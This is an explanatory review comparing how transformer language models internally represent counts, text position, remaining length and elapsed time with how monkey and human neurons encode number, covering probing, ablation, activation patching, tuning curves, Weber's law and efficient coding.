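# How language models internally track counts, position, budgets and time, compared with how brains encode magnitude

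## What it means to track a quantity, in neurons and in transformers

Animals keep approximate track of quantities, such as how many items are in front of them or how long an interval has lasted, and some neurons in their brains change their activity as those quantities change. Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also keep internal estimates of quantities, including how far into a text they are, how many characters are on the current line, and how much of an answer is still to come. Neuroscientists and AI researchers study both with similar tools and have similar problems interpreting the results.

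In the loosest sense, a system tracks a quantity when part of its internal state changes systematically as the quantity changes. By that standard, a tree tracks its age in its rings, although nothing in the tree depends on the number of rings. Stronger senses require the system to use its estimate of the quantity or to be able to report it. It is harder to say whether such tracking amounts to situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances.

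### How a transformer processes text

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Software cuts the text into tokens, often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with an integer. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describe this list of integers as the model's only "sensory" input. The model does not see the page, so it has to work out even the width of a line of text. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its own output.

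For each token the model keeps a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. The vector begins as a learned code for the token and passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. In simplified form, the update that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, is:

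new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention output combines the outputs of many attention heads. Each head compares the current token with earlier ones, weights them by relevance, and copies a weighted mixture of their information into the current vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Because layers add to the vector, what one layer writes can remain available to every later layer, even if none of them uses it.

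After the last layer, the model turns the vector of the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token and appends it to the text, then repeats the process until the model produces a special token that ends the answer. With the model's weights fixed, the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so any estimate of a quantity must come from those tokens and what the model learned in training. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) used this property to run finished answers through a model in a single pass, which gives the same internal states as when the answers were first generated.

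### What a single-neuron recording measures

A neuron signals by firing brief electrical pulses called action potentials. An experimenter detects these pulses with a fine metal electrode placed beside the cell and compares the firing rate, the number of pulses per second, under different conditions.

*Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* (Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder, 2026) reports recordings from 247 neurons in two rhesus monkeys, all in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), a region toward the back of the brain. The monkeys saw a number from one to five, shown as a group of dots or a numeral, and after a one-second delay had to release a handle that many times. During the delay, 85 of the neurons fired at rates that depended on the number but not on whether it had been shown as dots or a numeral. Each fired most for a preferred number and less for numbers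 further from it, a pattern known as a tuning curve.

A firing rate is roughly comparable to one measurement taken from a residual stream, but researchers can examine a model much more completely than a brain. The electrodes recorded a small sample of the cells in one area, whereas a researcher with a model's weights can read every number in every layer, then run the same text again with a single change. Another difference is that the monkeys' neurons stayed active through a second in which no new cue arrived, while a transformer's state does not change between tokens.

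### Four quantities in one task

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a search engine. Suppose a user asks an agent to finish a report within 50,000 tokens and ten minutes, and it has produced 30,000 tokens so far.

*Tokens elapsed* is that figure of 30,000. Anyone with the transcript could get the exact number by counting the tokens, but the transcript may not state it, so the model has to derive it.

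*Items counted* might be the number of case studies the agent has finished, out of the twelve the user wanted. The information needed to work out this number is also in the text, but it is scattered. Extracting the number requires deciding what qualifies as a case study and keeping a running total.

*Tokens remaining* can mean either the unused token budget or the remaining length of the answer. The unused budget is 50,000 − 30,000 = 20,000 tokens, which follows from the text as long as the limit appears in the prompt. The remaining length is the number of tokens the agent will actually write before it stops. Merzouk and colleagues define it as r = T − t, where t is the current position and T is the full length of the answer. The text so far contains only clues to T, such as a heading that reads "Conclusion". T also depends on chance, because software usually picks each token at random according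 to the model's probabilities. When they had a model answer each of a set of school maths problems ten times, an answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens on average, a variation that no forecast from the prompt alone could have eliminated.

*Clock time elapsed* differs from the other quantities because the same transcript can take different amounts of time to produce. The agent's 30,000 tokens took five minutes if they were generated at 100 tokens per second, but twelve and a half minutes, past the deadline, at 40 per second. If the transcript is identical in both cases, so are the model's internal states. A slow search tool can also take four minutes and add only a few lines of text. Unless something outside the model writes the time into the text, for instance as a timestamp on a tool's output, the model can only guess from typical speeds.

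### Reading a quantity out of a state

The standard tool for finding such estimates is the linear probe. A researcher runs the model on many texts, stores the internal state *h* at chosen positions, and labels each state with the true value of the quantity. The probe estimates that value as *w*·*h* + *b*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the state plus a constant. The researcher fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* on some of the examples and tests them on the rest, without changing the model.

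A probe's error has to be compared with a baseline. Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe to predict remaining length from the states of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, as it solved school maths problems. The probe was off by 34.5 tokens on average, compared with 70.2 for always guessing the median. When they trained the same kind of probe on shuffled labels, which no longer matched the states, the error rose to about 67. This test follows the logic of the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its success reflects its own capacity to memorise. The gap between the two scores is called the probe's selectivity. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that the original control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole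 sentences.

A probe should also be simple, because an elaborate one might compute the quantity itself from other information in the state, and its success would then tell us little about the model. Even a simple probe doesn't show how the model encodes the quantity. Gurnee and colleagues used a linear probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku to predict the number of characters since the last line break almost perfectly (R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the model represents the count along a curve that twists through several dimensions, not along a straight line.

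Neuroscientists do much the same with firing rates. Seidler and colleagues used a linear classifier to decode the instructed number from neural activity in the delay before the monkeys moved. It was correct 66.5% of the time, where chance was 20%.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

A probe can decode information that the rest of the network doesn't use. It can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the target. For example, a probe for the number of tokens elapsed might detect phrases that writers tend to use near the end of a report, even if the model keeps no count.

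Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that a probe can read a count from a state that has no effect on the model's answer. They trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as its tokens, to report how many shapes a picture contained, and it learned to do so perfectly. In the final layers, a probe could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the patches that held shapes. Yet when the researchers copied such a patch's state from a picture with two shapes into a picture with one, the answer did not change. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total poorly, but the same copying changed the answer from one to two. A weak probe result therefore does not prove that a state is irrelevant. The network was small and its pictures artificial, though the pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

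Work on language supports the same conclusion. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on ordinary data with models trained on data where a given linguistic property was useless for the task, and probes detected the property about equally well in both. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke model states down into features, which are directions that become active for particular kinds of input. Deleting the features that only the probe used changed the model's output much less than deleting those that both the probe and the model used.

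### Testing for use by intervention

To find out whether a model uses a quantity, researchers edit its internal state and watch what it does next. Ablation removes something. If *w* is the direction a probe has found, one can subtract the part of the state that lies along it:

*h*(new) = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

The probe now returns the same value for every input. If the model's behaviour gets worse, the deleted information probably mattered. If nothing changes, the test shows little because, as Barez and colleagues stress, the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same result by another path. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also warns that setting activity to zero or filling it with noise can push a model into states it never enters in normal use. The model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the quantity.

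Activation patching avoids some of this by using states the model itself produces. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher stores activity from a run on one input, writes it over the matching activity during a run on another, and observes the output. In the report-writing agent, a researcher could copy the part of the state that seems to carry the count of elapsed tokens from token 45,000 to token 10,000. If the agent then began to wrap up, that would be good evidence that it uses the count.

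Gurnee and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Erasing the part of the state that carries the count harmed predictions of line breaks much more than predictions of other tokens. Replacing it with the average state for a different count changed where the model broke the line. The specificity of the first result and the direction of the second are far stronger evidence that the model uses the count than the probe was.

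Steering, in which the researcher adds activity along a direction, is easy to overinterpret. Merzouk and colleagues made answers longer or shorter by pushing the model's state along their probe's direction. They say this lets them control length but does not show that the model uses its own estimate when it is not being steered. They did not test whether pushing in a random direction would have the same effect.

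### The same gap in neuroscience

Recording neurons, like probing a language model, can show that activity correlates with a quantity, but not that the activity causes behavior. The best recordings provide slightly stronger evidence. In the handle-release task, Seidler and colleagues could predict from activity before the first movement whether a monkey would make one release too many, one too few or the right number, with 47% to 55% accuracy against a chance level of 33%. The activity was therefore correlated with what the monkey was going to do, not just with what it had seen. But another brain area could still have driven both the recorded neurons and the hand.

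Testing whether number neurons produce number judgments takes stimulation, lesions or drugs, and the results so far cast doubt on the assumption that they do. DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, injected two monkeys with muscimol, which suppresses neural firing. They targeted VIP and, in separate sessions, its neighbour LIP (the lateral intraparietal area), where other researchers had also found neurons that respond to number. The monkeys chose the display with more red dots or, as a comparison, the one with the redder hue. Silencing VIP had no detectable effect on accuracy in about 65,000 trials. It slowed responses to displays on the opposite side of the visual field, equally in both tasks. Silencing LIP lowered accuracy from 86% to 81% in the trials where the drug acted most strongly, but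 colour judgments suffered at least as much as number judgments.

This does not show that the neurons play no part in behaviour. The drug reached only one hemisphere at a time, and the task required comparing numbers, not producing them. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* also found that brains can make up for an inactivated region. A null result is therefore weak evidence, as it is in a language model with spare copies of a mechanism. The review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* cites an earlier lesion study in which such neurons did matter for behaviour. For now, the causal role of number neurons in monkeys is less certain than that of the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The causal role of number-selective neurons in zebrafish is also uncertain, and the review *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number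 Sense* lists direct manipulation of those circuits as future work.

### Four separate claims

"The model knows how many tokens it has used" can mean at least four things, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means for the agent's tokens elapsed | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can recover the count from the agent's internal state | Accuracy on new texts, well above controls |
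| Used | The agent's behaviour, such as when it starts to conclude, depends on that state | Ablation or patching that changes the behaviour as predicted |
| Reportable | The agent can state its internal estimate when asked | Answers that shift when an intervention shifts the estimate |
| Correct | The estimate, or the stated number, matches the true count | Comparison with an actual count of the tokens |

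An estimate decoded from a model can be badly wrong. In one long answer that Merzouk and colleagues picked out as an illustration, the decoded estimate of remaining length jumped from 71 to 277 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", while the true figure was about 800. An accurate report also doesn't have to come from an internal count. If software prints "30,000 of 50,000 tokens used" in the transcript, the agent can copy the number.

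In animals, using a number is harder to separate from reporting it, because a monkey can only answer by acting. In the experiment by Seidler and colleagues, releasing the handle was both the behaviour the number was supposed to guide and the only report of it. One monkey's releases were correct in 61% of trials and the other's in 56%.

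## How brains encode number: tuning curves, compression and saturation

The VIP neurons that Seidler and colleagues recorded each fired most for one number of hand movements. Other neurons have no preferred number and fire faster, or slower, as the number of items increases. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* (2025) treats these as the two broad classes of neural response to numerosity, the number of items in a set as perceived, not as written in digits.

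A tuned code represents a number by which neurons are most active, much as each place cell in the hippocampus responds to one location. A monotonic code represents it by how active the neurons are. A linear probe can read a number from either code, so researchers have to plot the responses of single neurons over a wide range of numbers to tell the two apart.

### Neurons with a preferred number

In 2002, Andreas Nieder, David Freedman and Earl Miller reported neurons tuned to number in the monkey prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) describes the matching task used in much of this research. A monkey sees a group of dots, waits through a short delay, and responds only when a group with the same number appears. More dots usually cover more area and sit closer together, so a monkey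 could succeed by judging area or density instead of number. Experimenters cannot equalise all such properties at once, so they equalise different ones in separate sets of displays.

Monkeys confuse 4 with 5 more often than 2 with 5, and their errors spread more widely as the numbers grow. This roughly follows Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable difference between two magnitudes is a fixed proportion of their size, called the Weber fraction. For targets from 4 to 30, Nieder reports an average Weber fraction of 0.55 for two monkeys, and the same figure for 20 people who saw the dots too briefly to count them. With a target of 10 dots, both groups could tell 15.5 dots from the target about half the time. Two carrion crows did much worse, at 1.42, though Nieder thinks this may be partly because their test used wider gaps between numbers and didn't force them to be precise.

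Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, compared the monkeys' errors with the tuning curves of their prefrontal neurons. On a linear axis, neurons that preferred larger numbers had wider curves, and the curves fell more steeply towards smaller numbers than towards larger ones. On a compressed axis, where large numbers sit closer together, the curves were more symmetric and more similar in width. The compression was already present while the monkeys were looking at the dots, and it did not increase while they held the number in memory.

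Those experiments used small numbers, but Nieder's group later tested monkeys with up to 30 dots. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* (Nieder, 2017) shows a prefrontal neuron from that work whose response peaks clearly at six. It also describes neurons that respond to a preferred number whether the monkey sees dots or hears a series of sounds. About 13% of the prefrontal neurons in that experiment were tuned to number in both formats while the monkey remembered the number.

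Human recordings come from patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons. In *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018) recorded 585 neurons in nine such patients, in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus. The patients did simple sums with numbers from one to five, shown as dots or numerals. About 16% of the neurons were tuned to the number of dots and 3% to numerals, with little overlap between the two groups. Firing fell gradually with distance from the preferred number for dots but abruptly for numerals, so a neuron preferring "3" responded hardly more to "4" than to "5". This part of the brain therefore has largely separate codes for perceived quantities and written numbers, whereas many of the monkeys' VIP neurons responded alike to both.

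These recordings come from few people, and *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* (2026) notes that they are biased towards neurological patients and a small set of brain regions. Brain imaging covers the whole brain in healthy people but measures neural activity only indirectly.

### Neurons that rise or fall with number

Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found neurons in LIP, which is next to VIP, whose firing rises or falls steadily as the number of dots increases. They showed two monkeys 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots for 400 milliseconds. The monkeys only had to look at a target on the other side of the screen and did not have to judge the number, but the number predicted the size of their liquid reward. Each LIP neuron responds to one part of the visual field, so the experimenters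 placed all the dots inside that part.

Of the 57 neurons, 14 fired faster as the number of dots grew and 17 fired more slowly. Between 2 and 32 dots, the rising neurons gained about 22 pulses per second on average and the falling ones lost about 20. Dot size, density, total area and expected reward did not explain the pattern. Colour also affected firing, but the effect of number remained after controlling for colour. The neurons began to distinguish large numbers no later than small ones, which suggests that they respond to the whole display at once rather than counting the dots one by one.

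Monotonic neurons could supply the input for tuned ones. Roitman and colleagues relate their results to computer models in which "summation" units add up the items and "number" units combine their outputs. Suppose one summation unit switches on when the total reaches four and another when it reaches five. A number unit that the first excites and the second inhibits will respond only to four. If the summation units switch on gradually, the number unit will also respond weakly to three and five, which gives it a tuning curve. Roitman and colleagues propose that LIP neurons provide this kind of input to tuned neurons elsewhere, but they did not test whether the two groups are connected.

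Monotonic responses to number occur in birds as well as in monkeys. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* (2026) reports recordings from a visual area of the forebrain while pigeons discriminated numbers of items. Of 467 neurons, 191 responded to number, all of them roughly monotonically. Responses rose with number in 155 of these neurons and fell in 36.

### Could a noisy rising neuron pass for a tuned one?

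Researchers usually define a neuron's preferred number as the one that produces its highest average response. By this definition, every neuron has a preferred number, even one whose response simply rises as the number increases.

Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, showed by simulation that neurons can appear tuned to particular numbers when none are. Each of their two simulated brain areas had 50 rising neurons, 50 falling neurons and no tuned ones. A rising neuron's response to *n* items was 40.2 + 9.01 ln *n*, plus random noise. Without noise, the response was about 52.7 for four items and 54.7 for five, a difference of only 2. In the noisier area the noise had a standard deviation of 4, so more than a third of the time a neuron would respond more strongly to four items than to five. Many rising neurons therefore appeared to prefer four,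 or even three. When Chen and Verguts sorted the neurons by apparent preference and averaged them, they got smooth, overlapping tuning curves like those published from experiments.

Their criticism concerned recordings that Pooja Viswanathan and Nieder had made from monkeys that had never learned a number task. Viswanathan and Nieder had interpreted the neurons as tuned, but most of the neurons preferred one or five, the two ends of the range, which is what noisy monotonic neurons would produce.

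Some replies to Chen and Verguts are better than others. Nieder cites tuned neurons in untrained monkeys as evidence that training does not create the tuned code, but this cannot answer Chen and Verguts because they reinterpreted those same recordings. Another reply is that preferred numbers are reliable. In the 2018 human study, Kutter and colleagues cross-validated each neuron's preferred number on separate trials and found an average correlation of 0.83. That rules out pure noise, but a mixture of neurons whose firing rises or falls with number could also score well if most of them reliably preferred five or one. Five was the most common preferred number in that study.

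Testing a wider range of numbers makes it much easier to distinguish tuned neurons from those whose response simply rises with number. A rising neuron tested with 1 to 30 dots should respond most near 30, not at six. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues, in *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers* (2023), tested 801 neurons from 17 patients with epilepsy, using displays of zero to nine dots. They classed 121 as selective for number. Some neurons preferred each of the ten values, and the number preferring each value varied no more than expected by chance. If these were noisy monotonic neurons, their preferences would have clustered around zero and nine. These results are hard to explain unless a substantial number of the neurons were truly tuned.

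Some neurons classed as tuned may not be. In the recordings by Seidler and colleagues, 40 of the 85 number neurons preferred one movement and only five preferred three. The tuning curves were consistent across separate halves of the data, but some of the neurons that preferred one may simply fire less as the number increases.

The review *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense* reports that the accumulating evidence favours tuned neurons, but the brain may well use both tuned and monotonic ones. Nieder suggests that which type appears depends on the task. Recognising exactly three items favours tuned neurons, whereas judging which of two quantities is larger favours monotonic ones. Consistent with this, monkeys that judge whether one vibration is faster than another have monotonic neurons for vibration frequency, and monkeys that tap out intervals have neurons tuned to particular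 durations. The direct test would be to train the same monkeys on both kinds of task with the same quantity, but Nieder wrote in 2017 that nobody had done this.

### How tuning curves can produce Weber's law

A simple formula describes tuned neurons with logarithmic compression:

r(*n*) = exp(−(ln *n* − ln *p*)² / 2*s*²)

Here *n* is the number of items, *p* is the neuron's preferred number, *r* is its response as a fraction of the maximum, and *s* sets the width of the curve. The natural logarithm, ln, turns equal ratios into equal distances, so 10 and 20 are as far apart on this scale as 100 and 200.

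To find where the response falls to half its maximum, set r(*n*) = ½ and solve:

|ln *n* − ln *p*| = *s*√(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18*s*

If *s* = 0.25, for example, the distance is about 0.294 on the logarithmic scale. The response therefore falls to half its maximum when the number of items is smaller or larger than the preferred number by a factor of 1.34.

| Preferred number | Range at half height | Width of range | Response to one extra item |
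|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 to 5.4 | 2.4 | 67% of maximum |
| 20 | 14.9 to 26.8 | 11.9 | 98% of maximum |

The neuron that prefers 20 has a curve five times as wide as the neuron that prefers 4, so one extra item barely affects it. Its response falls to 67% only at 25 items, because 25 is to 20 as 5 is to 4. If preferred numbers are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale and the neurons are equally noisy, the smallest difference the whole population can detect is the same proportion of the number at every size, which is Weber's law.

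The formula cannot represent zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but human brains evidently do. *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero* (Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons that respond to zero as part of the ordered series of numbers, although the response to an empty display differed from the responses to other small numbers. A purely logarithmic scale is therefore at best an approximation for positive numbers.

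### A logarithmic scale, or noise that grows?

Weber's law does not by itself show that the brain uses a logarithmic scale. Suppose it does, and represents *n* items as ln *n* plus random noise with the same standard deviation, σ, at every size. How well someone can tell *a* items from *b* then depends on

(ln *b* − ln *a*) / σ√2

which changes only with the ratio of *b* to *a*. The √2 is there because both quantities are noisy.

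Now suppose that the scale is linear but the noise grows with the number, so that its standard deviation is *wn* for some constant *w*. Researchers call this scalar variability. The corresponding expression is

(*b* − *a*) / *w*√(*a*² + *b*²)

If both numbers double, the top and bottom of the fraction double too, so this also depends only on the ratio.

The logarithmic and linear accounts are close even numerically. With σ and *w* both set to 0.2, both predict that people will pick the larger of 10 and 12 items about 74% of the time. For 10 and 20 items, the logarithmic account predicts 99.3% and the linear one 98.7%, a difference small enough for a few lapses of attention to hide.

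Collecting more "which is larger?" choices would not reveal the internal scale without some independent knowledge of the noise. Stretching or squeezing the scale leaves every choice the same, as long as the values keep their order and the noise is transformed with them. For example, taking the logarithm of the noisy values in the linear account gives a logarithmic scale with nearly constant noise and the same choices.

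The shape of people's and monkeys' errors doesn't show whether the brain's number scale is logarithmic or linear either. In matching tasks, their error curves are skewed on a linear axis and symmetric on a logarithmic one. Nieder takes this as evidence for Fechner's law, which holds that the sensation of a magnitude grows with its logarithm. But a linear scale whose noise grows with the number also produces this skew, because it leads people to accept numbers that are too large more readily than numbers that are too small.

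Neural tuning curves also measure the average response, separately from the noise. If tuned neurons used a linear scale and only became less precise for larger numbers, their curves should widen with the preferred number but stay symmetric on a linear axis. The curves that Nieder and Miller recorded were asymmetric. That is good evidence for compression in prefrontal neurons, although the compression may not be logarithmic. Power functions, such as a square root or a cube root, also compress large numbers and are hard to distinguish from a logarithm over a small range.

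Monotonic neurons have provided less evidence about whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. The firing of the rising neurons in LIP had an average correlation of 0.86 with the number of dots and 0.82 with its logarithm. For the falling neurons, the correlation was slightly stronger with the logarithm (−0.82) than with the number itself (−0.73). Roitman and colleagues concluded that their data did not strongly support either scale. The question is easier to study in language models, because the network adds no random noise to its internal values.

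Recent behavioural work suggests that the noise varies with the range of numbers people expect. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026) asked 36 people to estimate how many dots they had seen for half a second. Participants knew the range the number came from, which was always centred on 60. When there were 60 dots, the standard deviation of the estimates was 4.2 for a range of 50 to 70, 6.8 for 40 to 80 and 8.4 for 30 to 90.

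Scalar variability requires variation to grow in proportion to the number, but within each range it did not. It was largest near the middle and smaller towards the ends, partly because participants could not choose answers outside the range. A logarithmic scale still fitted the answers better than a linear one, and Prat-Carrabin and Woodford estimate that it best describes about 88% of people in this task. In another task, where people compared the averages of two series of written numbers, the figure was 46%, though some of the difference may come from the use of numerals. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that each person uses a single number scale, with a fixed amount of noise, for every task.

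### Why a logarithmic scale can be efficient

Efficient coding is the hypothesis that brains use their limited capacity to represent the world as informatively as possible. It predicts that brains represent values on a logarithmic scale if small values are common enough.

Let *x* be a quantity and m(*x*) its internal value, with constant noise σ. The slope m′(*x*) is how much the internal value changes when *x* changes a little. The ratio m′(*x*)/σ measures how precisely the system can distinguish *x* from its neighbours. It is the square root of a standard statistical measure called Fisher information. The total range of internal values is limited, for instance because neurons have a maximum firing rate:

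∫ m′(*x*) d*x* = M

A steeper slope in one place therefore requires a shallower one elsewhere. Let p(*x*) be how often each value occurs. When the noise is low, the scale that carries the most information about *x* is the one that maximises

∫ p(*x*) ln m′(*x*) d*x*

Adding a little slope at *x* increases this total at a rate of p(*x*)/m′(*x*). If the rate were higher at one value than at another, moving some slope between them would improve the code. At the optimum the rate must be the same everywhere, so

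m′(*x*) ∝ p(*x*)

In other words, the system should be most precise about the values it meets most often. If the frequency of a value is proportional to 1/*x*, the slope is A/*x* for some constant A, and adding up the slope gives

m(*x*) = A ln *x* + B

The smallest noticeable difference is proportional to σ/m′(*x*) = σ*x*/A. It grows in proportion to *x*, as Weber's law requires.

If values range from 1 to 64 and their frequency is proportional to 1/*x*, each of the six doublings (1 to 2, 2 to 4, and so on up to 32 to 64) contains one sixth of all cases. A logarithmic scale matches this distribution because it gives each doubling one sixth of its length. A linear scale would give more than half its length to values between 32 and 64, and under 2% to values between 1 and 2.

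The general principle has support outside number. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* (2025) applies the same relation to the orientation of lines. Horizontal and vertical edges are more common than oblique ones in photographs of natural and built scenes, and behavioural and neural measurements both show greater precision for horizontal and vertical orientations.

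For number, the argument depends on how often people encounter each number. *Evidence for a Low Number Prior in Children's Intuitive Number Sense* (2025) reports that children and adults behave as if they expect small numbers, in line with earlier work suggesting that the number of objects in natural scenes follows a falling power law. But the best scale is logarithmic only if frequency falls as 1/*x*. If it fell as 1/*x*², the best scale would be B − A/*x*, which flattens much sooner. On that scale, 10 and 20 are ten times as far apart as 100 and 200.

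The result also depends on what the encoding optimises. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford object that an observer seldom needs to maximise information. If the aim is to minimise the average squared error, their general solution implies that the slope of the scale should be proportional to the cube root of the frequency. With frequencies proportional to 1/*x*, the scale is then proportional to *x* raised to the power 2/3, which compresses large numbers much less than a logarithm does. They suggest that people adapt quickly to the current range of numbers while keeping some logarithmic compression suited to a lifetime of mostly small numbers.

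Some models assume a logarithmic scale. *Efficient numerosity estimation under limited time* (2025), for example, starts from this assumption, works out how the noise should depend on viewing time, and tests the model on estimates from 400 people. A good fit supports the model as a whole, but not any explanation of why the scale is logarithmic. Similarly, a logarithmic scale in a language model would be consistent with efficient coding, but would not show that training produced it because it was efficient.

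### Compression and saturation

Compression and saturation make large numbers harder to tell apart in different ways. With logarithmic compression, every doubling adds the same amount to the internal value, however large the number. A saturating response stops changing beyond a certain point. A code that followed the number up to four and then stayed flat would distinguish 2 from 4 but not 10 from 20, whereas a logarithmic code would distinguish both pairs equally well.

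Neurons have a maximum firing rate, so a neuron whose firing rate rises logarithmically with number must eventually saturate. An experimenter can test for saturation by increasing two numbers while keeping their ratio constant. If the difference between the two responses stays the same, the response is compressed but not saturated. In a population of tuned neurons, saturation would mean that no neuron prefers a number above some limit. This is harder to establish, because a neuron that responds most to the largest number tested may prefer an even larger one.

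*Distinct Neural Signatures for Very Small and Very Large Numerosities* (Fornaciai and Park, 2017) summarises three regimes of human number perception. Up to about four items, people recognise the number quickly and almost without error, an ability called subitizing. Above that, the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the number, in line with Weber's law. When the items are so dense that they merge into a texture, this difference grows only with the square root of the number.

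In the square-root regime, the Weber fraction falls as the number of dots grows, which is the opposite of saturation. If people needed a difference of 20 dots at 100, they would need 40 at 400, so the fraction would fall from 20% to 10%. Weber's law predicts that they would need 80. With constant internal noise, this pattern corresponds to a square-root scale, which is less compressed than a logarithmic one. Where the regime begins depends on both the number of dots and how crowded they are. Fornaciai and Park cite a threshold of about 2.3 dots per square degree of visual angle at the centre of gaze and about 1.2 at five degrees from the centre, where vision is less sharp.

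They also recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 33 people who watched displays of 1 to 4 or 100 to 400 dots. For both ranges, activity over the back right of the head depended on the number of dots at about 160 to 180 milliseconds. Earlier activity, at around 100 milliseconds, differed between the ranges. The two ranges may therefore go through different early visual processing before a shared later stage, although scalp recordings cannot show what individual neurons are doing.

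Single neurons encode numbers in the subitizing range differently from larger numbers. In the 2023 study, Kutter and colleagues had patients say whether the number of dots they had just seen was odd or even. On average, errors began to rise steeply at 3.7 dots and response times at 3.6. The neurons' tuning changed at about the same point. Neurons that preferred zero to three had equally narrow tuning curves, while above four or five the curves widened steadily with the preferred number. The formula with a constant *s* does not fit the lower part of this range, because it makes the curve of a neuron that prefers one a third as wide as that of a neuron that prefers three.

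Neurons that preferred small numbers also fired below their resting rate when the patient saw other numbers, whereas neurons that preferred four or more returned to that rate. Kutter and colleagues suggest that inhibition from neighbouring neurons sharpens the code for small numbers, though they did not test this directly.

The evidence for a change in precision near four is stronger than the evidence for two separate number systems. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* (2021) used brain imaging and found a similar network of six regions tuned to number whether people saw 1 to 7 items or 1 to 64. Imaging pools the activity of many neurons, however, so two mechanisms could share the same regions. Kutter and colleagues themselves suggest that subitizing enhances the estimation system for small numbers when people pay attention, rather than replacing it.

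Saturation is clearest in visual working memory, which briefly holds information about objects after they disappear. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus, the fold that contains VIP, rises with the number of objects a person has to remember and levels off at their memory capacity. *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* (Dell'Acqua, Sessa and colleagues, 2024) puts that capacity at about three objects on average. This is close to the subitizing limit, and earlier work had found that people who can remember more objects can also subitize more.

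Estimating larger numbers does not seem to depend on this memory. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured both abilities in 41 students. In one task, the students had to notice a colour change among two, three or five squares. In the other, they picked the larger of two groups of dots, one of which always contained 16 or 32. The two abilities were not correlated. With so few participants, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but a signal that levels off at three or four objects cannot by itself distinguish 16 dots from 20.

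## How language models represent the size of written numbers

When a prompt contains "300", the model has to work out how large that number is. Counting 300 words of text is a different task, because the total isn't written in the text. A model could be good at one task and poor at the other, and most research on numbers in language models concerns only written numbers.

Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the token for "300" has no built-in connection to the one for "301". Mistral 7B splits numbers into single digits. Either way, the model has to learn how large each number is from the training texts that contain it. Researchers have variously described the representations inside trained models as logarithmic, linear, a set of circles, and a mixture of size and spelling.

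### Logarithmic or linear?

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits and trained linear probes to recover those numbers. The predictions correlated closely with the true values, and more flexible probes did no better. "Linearly" in the title refers to the type of probe. Because the numbers varied so widely, the probes predicted log₂ *x*, the base-2 logarithm, instead of *x*. Zhu and colleagues did not try a probe for *x*, so their result is not evidence that the models space numbers evenly rather than logarithmically.

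They also tested whether the models use the information that probes recover. Pushing Mistral's state along the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19 made the answer to a sum larger in 73% of cases, although any increase counted as a success. Probes could still recover a number's value from the states at the words after it, but replacing those states had almost no effect on the answer.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing more directly. They took numbers near successive powers of ten and used principal component analysis (PCA) to project the model's states onto the direction along which they varied most. They then compared each gap between neighbouring powers with the previous gap. The ratio is 1 on a logarithmic scale and 10 on a linear scale. In six models, it was between 0.54 and 1.33.

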